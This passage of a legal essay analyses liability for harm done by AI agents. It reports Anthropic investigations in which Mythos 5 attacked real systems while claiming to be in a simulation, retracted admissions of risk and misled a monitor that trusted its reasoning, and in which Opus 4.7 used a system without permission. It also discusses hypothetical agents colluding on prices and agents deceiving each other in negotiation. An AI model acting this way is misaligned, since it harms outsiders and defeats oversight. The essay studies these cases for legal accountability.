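But unlike the original model, the copies had not read Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access. Knowing this could sensibly change how a model interpreted the same evidence. The copies were also answering a direct question, while the original model had no particular reason to comment on every web page. So the gap between 79% and 1% exaggerates the bias. It would be fairer to give a fresh copy the original prompt and all the evidence up to a certain point, then ask what it concluded.

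### Questions during the session

The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Around action 70, soon after the model committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that it might be. By action 250 only about 15% did, and the figure was close to zero when the model published the package around action 1,400.

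The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%.

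Anthropic points out that if a model gives two contradictory answers, at least one cannot be an honest report of its beliefs, but this doesn't tell us which. A model that lowers its estimate under questioning might be hiding a doubt, or it might never have had a stable estimate and give whatever answer best fits what it is already doing.

### Changing the evidence

The most informative experiments changed what the model had read and let it continue from there. Anthropic went back to action 67, just before the model committed to its plan, and added technical details that made the internet look more obviously real. The share of continuations in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of continuations, as it had without the added details.

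When the researchers added a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet, the model never went on with its original route to publishing the package, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder to leave outside systems alone stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent actions made it more likely to continue.

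These results undermine the July explanation. If the model had attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, good evidence that they were real should have made it attack less often.

The edited transcripts don't prove that the model's original belief that it was in a simulation was insincere. A woman who takes someone else's umbrella, honestly thinking it is hers, is not a thief, even if she would have taken it knowing it wasn't. Her legal guilt depends on what she knew at the time. The edited transcripts mainly show what the model would have done if it had known more, which may matter more to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

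The method is limited because another Claude model wrote the simulated results of later actions and AI graders classified most of the output. The edited transcripts also included the model's earlier actions, so some of its misbehaviour may simply have continued a pattern. But comparing two versions of the same transcript provides better evidence than the model's answers to questions, because it does not depend on the model describing itself honestly.

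### Signs of doubt in the model's activity

Anthropic also used the tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real, although the model had written nothing of the kind. A second tool, which compares activity with the patterns that usually come before particular words, found slightly more signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" when the model called the environment simulated (11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in comparable text).

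Anthropic calls these results inconclusive, which seems right. The describing tool sometimes reported that the model was "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so the tool may only have been describing the text.

Anthropic says it trusts chains of thought and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is a little surprising, since relying on the chain of thought had caused its mistake in July. One of Anthropic's automated monitors also flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic showed the monitor the actions without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. noze concludes that a monitor should not rely mainly on what a model says about itself.

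### The other two models

Opus 4.7 seems to have been mistaken about whether it had permission to use the company's system. In edited versions of its transcript, adding proof that the company was an established business barely changed how often the model engaged with the system (69% before and 67% after). Adding a notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

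The model's belief that it had permission probably influenced what it did, but it had barely thought about whether the belief was true. It questioned who owned the system or whether it was authorised in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked if it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they then asked who had given that permission, it always conceded that it had none. An honest mistake like this would be a defence under a rule that requires knowledge, but not under a negligence rule, because the obvious question of who had given permission was enough to expose it.

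The research model took more care. It ran tests to find out whether the internet was real, and the evidence was mixed. The security certificates were genuine, for example, but some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. A separate copy judged 66% of the same evidence to be real, compared with 31% in the original session, which again suggests bias. When asked about this later, the model always acknowledged at least some bias.

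The model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it had seemed in July. When Anthropic replayed the session from the point where the model recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. A court would still judge a person by what they did, and this model did stop, but a developer cannot rely on it to stop again. Anthropic got much better results by telling the model that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model then always did so within four turns of losing its target.

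### Wilful blindness or recklessness

Mythos 5 seems at first to be a clear case of wilful blindness. It suspected that the internet was real, never tested this systematically, and explained away each new sign that it was. For example, when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

Under the two-part *Global-Tech* test, though, the model would have had to believe that the internet was very probably real, and it put the probability at 5% or less. Failing to check is also different from taking steps to avoid the answer. The model's explanations resemble the purely psychological avoidance that the Third Circuit accepted in 2016. But a person who talks himself out of a suspicion completely no longer believes that the fact is probable, so his avoidance keeps him from meeting the first part of the test. The *Model Penal Code* has the same gap, since it acquits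 anyone who actually believes that the fact is false.

Recklessness fits better because it requires only awareness of a substantial and unjustified risk. A 5% chance is enough if the possible harm is serious and there is no good reason to take the risk. For example, firing a revolver at a stranger is inexcusable even if only one of its twenty chambers is loaded. Mythos 5 had considered that it might be about to attack the public, and all it could gain by going ahead was a test result.

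The mental state for a crime normally has to exist when the defendant commits the act. But judging by its answers to the same question at every stage, Mythos 5 was most aware of the danger when it chose its plan and least aware when it carried the plan out, more than 1,300 actions later. Nobody could go back and question a human defendant in this way. A prosecutor could argue that choosing the plan and publishing the package were one continuous course of conduct. Philosophers such as Zimmerman and Rosen trace blame for ignorance back to an earlier knowing fault, and this case would give them an unusually clear example of one.

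### Was the belief reasonable?

It was arguably reasonable for the models to believe they were in a simulation, because Anthropic had told them so in the prompt. Hacking tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence of a real one. Many of Claude models' training environments are also simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right.

That assumption can survive one piece of contrary evidence but not many. Suppose that 99 out of 100 hacking tasks like this one are simulated, and that the model sees something 20 times more likely to appear on the real internet than in a simulation. The chance that the internet is real is then:

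(0.01 × 20) ÷ (0.01 × 20 + 0.99) ≈ 17%

After a second, independent sign of the same strength, it is:

(0.01 × 400) ÷ (0.01 × 400 + 0.99) ≈ 80%

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it is a mistake to dismiss each sign separately. After the first sign, it is still reasonable to believe in the simulation, but not to publish malware, because there is a 17% chance of attacking real people. After the second sign, the belief is also unreasonable.

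Mythos 5 saw many more than two signs that its environment was real. To open a PyPI account, it searched for an email provider, then a phone number, then money to pay for the phone number. Even in July, Anthropic thought a human participant would probably have realized from this that the registry was real. Some of the model's reasons for believing in a simulation were poor. It took the systems' 2026 date as a sign that someone had staged them, but a model's training text ends before people start using the model, so the real date will nearly always look like the future. On this evidence, its belief was reasonable when it first reached the internet but had become unreasonable well before it published anything.

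A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute supports the same conclusion. The testers had deliberately switched on internet access, so the access was not the result of a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the institute as initially uncertain about "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

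The institute's later study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), reports that in simulated versions of the test, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The second finding does more to weaken a defence of mistake, although an answer to a direct question doesn't prove that the model had the same thought when it attacked. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

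METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published its findings. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses a different Anthropic document, using only that document as evidence. Most of the public information about the models' beliefs in the four incidents therefore still comes from Anthropic, which trained the models.

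### The innocent agent, and what the people knew

If a person deceives somebody else into committing a crime, the law can treat the deceiver as the one who committed it and the deceived person as an "innocent agent". In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, and a young child gave it to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder, even though the child who gave the poison had no guilty mind.

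The Claude incidents are similar in that people told the models something false, and the models then did what would have been a crime if a person had done it knowingly. But the mother knew what was in the bottle, whereas Anthropic believed its own statement that there was no internet access, and neither it nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration. The doctrine makes the deceiver responsible for a crime only if the deceiver has the mental state that the crime requires, and nobody had it in these incidents.

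The comparison also assumes that the agent is innocent, which is doubtful for Mythos 5. If a nurse noticed that the medicine smelled of laudanum, told herself it was probably fine and gave it to the baby, she would be responsible for her own recklessness. But if a model is only a tool, the doctrine is unnecessary, because a person who deliberately uses software to break into a computer has broken into it whether or not the software believed anything.

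A closer comparison is the shooting on the set of the film *Rust* in 2021. The crew had declared a revolver "cold", meaning it held no live ammunition, but it fired a live round that killed the cinematographer, Halyna Hutchins. A jury convicted the armourer, who was responsible for the guns, of involuntary manslaughter because of how carelessly she had done her job, although nobody claimed she had meant to load a live round.

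Negligence is also the natural claim against Anthropic and Irregular. A careful tester would check that a machine is offline before telling a hacking model that it is. Anthropic accepts that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also had transcripts, some for months, that showed models using the internet. As with OpenAI's unread self-harm scores, a court would have to decide whether a company has reason to know what is in records that nobody has examined. Anthropic could not have read every transcript, but it could have searched them for public internet addresses, as it later did with hundreds of millions of them.

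Anthropic's response would help its defence. It stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and notified the affected organisations four days later. OpenAI, by contrast, had resumed its test two days after a serious warning.

Anthropic also made a decision about Mythos 5's training that it now regrets. It trained two versions of the model, only one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked the way. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it more usable, although it did slightly worse on safety tests. A later experiment found that a version with more training on such tasks showed much less biased reasoning. The decision was probably not reckless given what Anthropic knew at the time, because the difference in the safety tests was within the normal variation between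 training runs. But Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models, which gave it a reason to look more closely.

Unlike Anthropic's staff, the UK institute's staff knew they were giving a model with its hacking safeguards switched off a real internet connection, and so a way to reach outsiders. Whether that was reckless depends on how likely they thought the model was to attack someone, and on whether a more realistic test was worth the risk. Internet access was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time, but Anthropic reports that it no longer is.

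## Proposals for judging harm without a human mind

Negligence was the natural claim in the Hugging Face and Claude incidents because it does not require anyone to have intended the intrusions. It is less useful when an act is illegal only if somebody did it with a particular state of mind, as with price-fixing. American antitrust law allows two shops to watch each other's prices and charge the same amount, but not to agree to do so. Scholars have proposed several ways to judge such agreements when software makes them.

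### A cartel that nobody planned

Suppose two furniture makers, Ashby and Birch, buy oak from the same sawmills, and each uses an AI agent to do it. Ashby's agent has instructions to keep the factory supplied and pay as little as possible. It writes to Birch's agent through the message system of an online timber market and suggests that neither of them bid more than $400 a load. Birch's agent accepts. The price had been about $500, and the companies buy 2,000 loads between them before anyone notices:

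2,000 × ($500 − $400) = $200,000 lost by the sawmills

Buyers who agree on a maximum price break the same law as sellers who agree on a minimum. The sawmills could recover $600,000, three times their losses, but only if they proved an agreement, which courts have traditionally called a "meeting of the minds". Nobody at either company read the messages. A criminal conviction would also require proof that the defendant knowingly joined the agreement.

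Ashby would probably be liable if a human buyer had done this, even against orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the purchasing agent of a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not pay into a local fund for attracting conventions. The Ninth Circuit upheld the company's criminal conviction even though his managers said they had told him not to take part. It would be odd if Ashby were better off because its buyer was a program.

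### Objective standards for companies

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that companies should not be able to reduce their obligations by replacing a person with an AI agent. They think today's AI agents don't have intentions in the way people do, so rules that depend on intent could end up protecting the companies that use them. They suggest two solutions:

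1. **Ascribed intention.** Courts presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.
2. **Reasonable care.** Courts ignore the program's intentions and ask whether the people who designed and used it took reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

Their main argument is that the best reasons for requiring proof of what someone was actually thinking do not apply to a program. Those reasons, they say, are to protect people's liberty and to avoid scaring them away from innocent or valuable activities. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making threats online had some awareness that his messages were threatening, because people might otherwise avoid legal speech. A program has no liberty to protect, and fear of a lawsuit does not deter it from producing legal speech.

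A chatbot company that fears defamation claims will probably block some true statements along with the false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' interests do not usually change the standard, since a deliberate lie about a politician is not protected just because people want to hear it. But this does not address the risk of losing true statements.

The two solutions can give different results for Ashby. If a court ascribes an intention to the agent, Ashby is a party to the agreement, no matter how careful the company was. If the court looks only at reasonable care, Ashby is liable only if it failed to take a sensible precaution, such as blocking messages to competitors. Ayres and Balkin do not discuss price-fixing, but their principle that using software should not reduce a company's obligations favours ascribing the intention.

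A more general worry is that objective standards don't distinguish accidents from deliberate wrongs. An agent that misread a price list and kept bidding $400 could cost the sawmills as much as one that made a secret deal, though most people would consider the secret deal much worse.

Ayres and Balkin would keep the distinction for people. For example, they say someone who designs a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, has acted with actual malice. An Ashby manager who hoped the agents would collude could likewise be guilty of more than carelessness. For the agents themselves, the distinction still helps in assessing risk. An agent that makes secret deals may find ways around ordinary controls, so reasonable care can require stronger controls from a company that knows about the deals. The law would lose a way of condemning the agent, but this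 is a small loss if the agent is not the kind of thing that can be blamed.

### Treating an agent's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay would keep intent and apply it to what AI systems do. They see intent as a tool that courts use to decide which promises to enforce, whom to blame and who must take extra care. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced it because his words and conduct had looked serious. Gervais and Nay argue that if a court can ignore what a man privately meant, it can treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional without deciding whether the agent has a mind. The intent would then count against the people or companies behind the agent.

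They list five factors for deciding when to do this:

1. **Autonomy.** The system starts actions or chooses methods that nobody specified.
2. **Persistence.** It keeps pursuing a goal and adapts when something gets in the way.
3. **Reliance.** Its design encourages people to trust it.
4. **Opacity.** Nobody can properly explain or reconstruct what it did.
5. **Context.** It operates in a high-risk field such as health care, or with vulnerable people such as children.

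Two experiments support the factors of autonomy and persistence. In one, an agent had to build a working web server with a login system while the researchers introduced problems such as missing software, blocked files and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, it sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal, and it rarely just repeated a failed command. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of problem occurred at once, apparently because small fixes were useless and it had to try a new approach.

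In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. One had instructions to minimise cost and the other to maximise revenue, and neither received a template or a strategy. They reached a deal every time and added terms that were not in their instructions. They also misled each other, for example by inventing budget limits.

The negotiation results are more relevant to Ashby. They show that an agent can adopt a dishonest tactic because it helps with an ordinary commercial goal. The server results are weaker evidence of anything like intent, because developers train agents to finish programming tasks, and a simple program can also persist. Zero changes of goal in 50 trials is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. Gervais and Nay had an AI coding agent create and run the experiments with little human guidance. They present this as another example of autonomy,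 but it also makes independent replication more important.

Under the five factors, the evidence about Ashby's agent is mixed. The agent proposed the deal without being told to and kept to it. But its messages explain its conduct, timber is not an especially sensitive field, and the sawmills relied on the agent only in assuming that its bids were independent. Gervais and Nay do not assign weights to the factors, but they also rely on the ordinary rule that someone who gives an agent a broad instruction bears the risk of how the agent carries it out. Ashby would therefore probably be liable to the sawmills.

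Ashby's negotiating agent would probably not be guilty of a crime. Gervais and Nay oppose attributing a guilty mind to software, and would ask whether Ashby's managers consciously took an unjustified risk by using the agent. Published evidence that negotiating agents deceive each other makes it harder for managers to claim they didn't know about the risk.

The list's biggest problem is that opacity and context have little to do with intent. An agent does not act more deliberately because nobody can explain its behaviour or because its user is a child. These are reasons to help the injured person, and courts could do so openly by changing the burden of proof or requiring more care. Gervais and Nay would answer that legal intent has always served such purposes, as when courts attribute intent to corporations. That reasonably describes much of civil law. But finding that an agent acted intentionally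 could also, for example, give an insurer a reason not to pay the victim, because liability insurance commonly excludes harm that the insured person intended.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, suggest measuring some of these qualities. Evaluators would score a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, and take the average. Suppose Ashby's agent scored 4, 3, 3, 4 and 4:

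(4 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4) ÷ 5 = 3.6

That would barely put it in the highest of five levels. Losing one point on any quality would reduce the average to 3.4 and move the agent down a level. Chiappetta and Mahari say the boundaries are provisional and that nobody has validated the test. They intend it mainly for deciding how much supervision a system needs, which seems a better use than deciding lawsuits. A high score would show that Ashby's agent can pursue a plan, but the sawmills would need evidence that it agreed on a price with Birch's agent.

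### Using the system as evidence about people

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, also examine how a system behaves, but they use it as evidence of what the people behind it intended, knew or neglected. They look at three things:

- The system's goals, including what its developers rewarded in training, can show what people intended.
- Its predictions, such as logged warnings and risk scores, can show what they should have foreseen.
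- Its safeguards can show whether they took enough care.

Mukherjee and Chang then draw a graph connecting the people, companies and AI systems, and weight each connection by how much it contributed to the harm.

One of their examples is the litigation over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US government alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their leases, and that the company's "pricing advisors" discouraged them from departing from its recommendations. In November 2025, a court gave preliminary approval to settlements in which 27 landlords would pay private plaintiffs $141.8 million. If the allegations are true, the software's purpose was to coordinate prices and the landlords chose to use it, which would be good evidence of an agreement between people.

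Ashby only wanted cheap oak, which is a lawful goal. Its agent's logs might contain warnings about collusion, and the agent might have had no safeguard against contacting competitors. That would be evidence of carelessness, but carelessness is not an agreement to fix prices, so the sawmills might lose their antitrust claim under this approach. Mukherjee and Chang accept that nobody is at fault for truly unforeseeable behaviour, but here the sawmills could lose even if the behaviour was foreseeable.

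Mukherjee and Chang's account of foreseeability may also be too broad. They suggest that a developer who trains a model on text describing a risk can't later claim ignorance of it. Developers train language models on text about almost every known risk, including cartels, so hardly anything would count as unforeseeable. The approach would then come close to strict liability, which Mukherjee and Chang say they do not want.

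They leave the exact limits to the courts, but a rule they borrow from product liability offers a better limit. It treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed. For example, a developer could put two purchasing agents in a simulated market and count how often they collude. If they colluded in 30 of 100 trials, the developer could not call the collusion unforeseeable. The same would be true if the developer refused to run the test, because the rule covers what a reasonable test would have found.

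### Tracing responsibility through human decisions

Hilbert argues that every output of an AI system results from several layers of human intention. Somebody always chooses what a machine-learning system should optimise, even if the system then learns to do it in unexpected ways. People also select the training data, put the system into a product, give it instructions and decide how to monitor it. On this view, courts should ask which decisions each party made, whether those decisions foreseeably contributed to the harm, and what share of the responsibility each party should bear.

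He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer of an ordinary die chooses its shape but not the result of any roll. Suppose a die causes damage whenever it lands on the same number five times in a row. The first roll can be anything, and the next four must match it:

(1/6)⁴ = 1/1,296 ≈ 0.08%

Hilbert gives the probability as 0.01%, roughly the chance of rolling a particular number five times in a row. If 1,000 people each roll the die five times, there is about a 54% chance that at least one of them will cause damage. The manufacturer does not know who will cause it, but does know the odds, and can warn people or design a safer die.

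In Ashby's case, Hilbert's method would lead a court to compare the decisions of everyone involved. The developer may have rewarded the model for getting good deals without penalising collusion. The company that built the purchasing service may have let its agents message competitors. Ashby told its agent to pay as little as possible and did not check how it did so. Each could be responsible for part of the harm, and Birch and its suppliers would be in a similar position.

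Existing antitrust law would make this difficult. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that a company liable for price-fixing cannot make the other participants pay their share. The sawmills could collect the full $600,000 from Ashby alone. Hilbert accepts that courts may hold several parties liable for the whole amount when their contributions can't be separated, but his approach would work better here if Congress changed the rule.

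The main objection to Hilbert's argument is that the intentions at each layer do not together amount to an intention to do what happened. An engineer who rewards a model for getting good deals intends it to get good deals. Tracing the cartel back to that decision explains how it came about, but does not show that the engineer agreed to fix prices. Hilbert replies that responsibility depends on how specific each person's intention was, and that a person who could have foreseen the general kind of harm can be negligent or reckless. This is sensible, but it means that his argument relies mostly on foreseeability. His method works well for identifying whom to sue for negligence or a defective product, but is less useful when the law requires somebody to have known about or agreed to a particular act.

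### If the company had been careful

The proposals disagree more when the company took good precautions. Suppose Ashby blocked messages to competitors, tested its agent for collusion and had someone review its activity every week, but the agents still coordinated by using the last two digits of their bids as signals.

| Proposal | Ashby took no precautions | Ashby was careful |
|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin: ascribed intention | Liable | Liable |
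| Ayres and Balkin: reasonable care | Liable | Not liable |
| Gervais and Nay | Probably liable | Probably liable |
| Mukherjee and Chang | Careless, but perhaps not party to an agreement | Not at fault |
| Hilbert | Responsible for a share | Responsible for a small share or none |

It seems wrong to make a careful company pay triple damages as a price-fixer, but letting it off completely would be unfair to the sawmills. If Ashby bought 1,200 of the 2,000 loads, it saved $120,000 at their expense. A court could make it return that money without finding that anyone at Ashby had done wrong, and award triple damages only if people there knew about the collusion or recklessly ignored the risk. This would require a change in antitrust law, but courts would not have to choose between punishing Ashby and letting it keep the profit.

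### The responsibility gap

If nobody at Ashby was careless, perhaps nobody is responsible for what the agents did. Andreas Matthias described this possibility in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough knowledge of it and control over it. The manufacturer of a machine that keeps learning from experience can't, in principle, predict what it will do later, and the person operating it may not be able to either. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they cause.

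Hilbert answers that present systems do not break the chain of human decisions. A system would break it only if it could replace its goals with new ones that did not derive from anything a person had given it. But Matthias can accept that people made all the earlier decisions. He argues that making a decision that leads to harm does not make someone responsible if they could not have known or controlled what would follow.

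To be held responsible, people often need to foresee only the general kind of harm. Someone who keeps a tiger does not know when it will escape or whom it will bite, but should know that it is dangerous. American law usually makes the owner of a wild animal strictly liable for injuries it causes. Gervais and Nay point out that courts did this without deciding whether animals have intentions. They add that AI systems are easier to connect to people than animals are, because somebody designed them.

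This reply works for most of the harms in the cases so far. OpenAI did not need to predict an attack on Hugging Face to know that giving hacking agents a route to the internet was dangerous. The reply works less well for the careful version of Ashby, which had tested its agent and had good reason to think it would not collude. If the test was adequate, perhaps nobody is to blame.

The sawmills could still get their money back. Hilbert suggests using insurance pools or funds like the US vaccine injury fund, which is financed by a tax on each dose. About 60% of that fund's awards are settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. Such a fund would not close Matthias's gap in blame, but that is not always a problem, because serious harm sometimes happens without anyone having done wrong. It would become a problem if a company could escape blame by removing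 people from its decisions. Courts can reduce this risk by requiring companies to justify their choice to use an unsupervised agent.

### Punishing the system or making it a person

Some scholars have considered holding the AI system itself responsible. Gabriel Hallevy proposed direct criminal liability for AI in 2010. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch took the idea seriously in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019) but rejected it. They examined cases where an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no human is sufficiently to blame.

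Abbott and Sarch thought the usual objections to convicting AI systems were weaker than they looked. Courts already convict corporations, which have no minds of their own, and a court might infer something like intent from how an AI system gathers information and pursues its goals. Convicting the system could condemn the harm publicly and give its developers a reason to be more careful. But it would require major legal changes, might encourage demands for AI rights, and could make criminal law look less serious. They preferred more modest changes, such as creating new offences for people who negligently design or operate AI systems, or naming a person responsible for each system.

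That conclusion seems right. If a court ordered Ashby to delete its agent, Ashby would bear the loss, and the developer could run another copy of the same model the next day. A fine would have to come out of money that somebody had given the agent. In either case, penalising the company or the people responsible would be simpler.

Legal personhood, which would let an AI system own property and be sued, raises similar problems. Some scholars would treat an advanced AI like a limited company and require it to carry insurance. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission did not adopt the idea. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood, and other American states have considered bills to ban it. In 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed letting AI agents own and run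 companies. According to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari responded by asking how anyone could hold an agent accountable if it had no money to lose and no body to imprison.

Giving the agent some money answers only part of Harari's objection. Mukherjee and Chang describe a Roman arrangement in which masters let enslaved people trade with a separate fund. The master was generally liable only up to the value of the fund, but fully liable for any transaction he had ordered. If Ashby's agent were a legal person with $50,000 of its own, the sawmills would recover at most about 8% of their $600,000 claim, unless they could also sue Ashby. Critics of AI personhood worry about this kind of shield against liability.

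Shruti Rajagopalan argues more broadly, in a paper summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that making an AI agent a legal person would not supply a human whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but they acted through human officials who could be held to account in these ways. The best case for personhood involves what the other Marginal Revolution post calls "untethered" agents, whose actions nobody can trace to an accountable person or company. A court might want to seize any money such an agent had to compensate victims, but it could probably do that by treating the money as abandoned or forfeited property.

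In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose giving AI agents legal duties without rights. They want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law, even if the user tells them to. Earlier scholars tended to imagine programmers translating particular laws into code, but a language model can read a statute and apply it to a new situation. Under this proposal, Ashby's agent should have recognised the offer to Birch as price-fixing and not made it.

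Preventing the cartel would be better than arguing about it in court afterwards. But the agent would often have to make difficult legal judgments, such as when responding to a competitor's bids becomes an agreement. It would also have to recognise that its actions had real consequences, which Mythos 5 failed to do. Gervais and Nay also object to giving duties to something that can't be punished or deterred. Their objection matters less if the duty is mainly a design standard, so that the developer is responsible for selling an agent that breaks the law too easily.

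### Rules that remove the question

Legislators can sometimes avoid these arguments by changing what a plaintiff has to prove or what a defendant is allowed to argue. California did this with Assembly Bill 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for harm. The bill became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. LASST cites it in its suit against OpenAI.

The law was mostly a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no case in which a defendant had won with that argument, though it did find one attempt, in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the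 airline to pay him $812.02.

Technology companies and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill would also stop defendants from presenting relevant evidence about an AI system's behavior. Legislators amended the bill that September, and the final text, California Civil Code section 1714.46, expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A company can therefore still argue that it could not have foreseen what its agent did.

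Because of this, the law might not help the sawmills much. If they sued under California's own antitrust statute, Ashby couldn't defend itself by saying that its agent acted independently. But it could still argue that it never agreed to anything, because the sawmills would have to prove that there was an agreement.

Ayres and Balkin mention a federal bill that went further, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which two senators introduced in December 2023. It would have removed the need to prove a state of mind when an AI system committed a financial crime or otherwise violated securities law, unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. The bill expired without becoming law. A similar rule for price-fixing would distinguish well between the two versions of Ashby, since only the careful company could use the exception.

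The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in the US Congress in early December, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This rule would suit the Hugging Face attack, where the developer was also running the agents. It would be harder to justify as the only rule in the Ashby case, because Ashby chose the agent's goal and kept the savings. If the sawmills could recover damages only from the developer, companies like Ashby would have less reason to supervise their agents.

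The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how the law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that negligence law can deal with harms caused by AI. Its statements can influence judges but do not bind them. The conclusion is plausible for injuries and damaged property, where a court can ask what a careful developer or user would have done. But the sawmills lost only money, and English courts, like American ones, often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence. The sawmills would probably have to rely on competition law, and so would still need to show that the companies had coordinated their prices through their agents.
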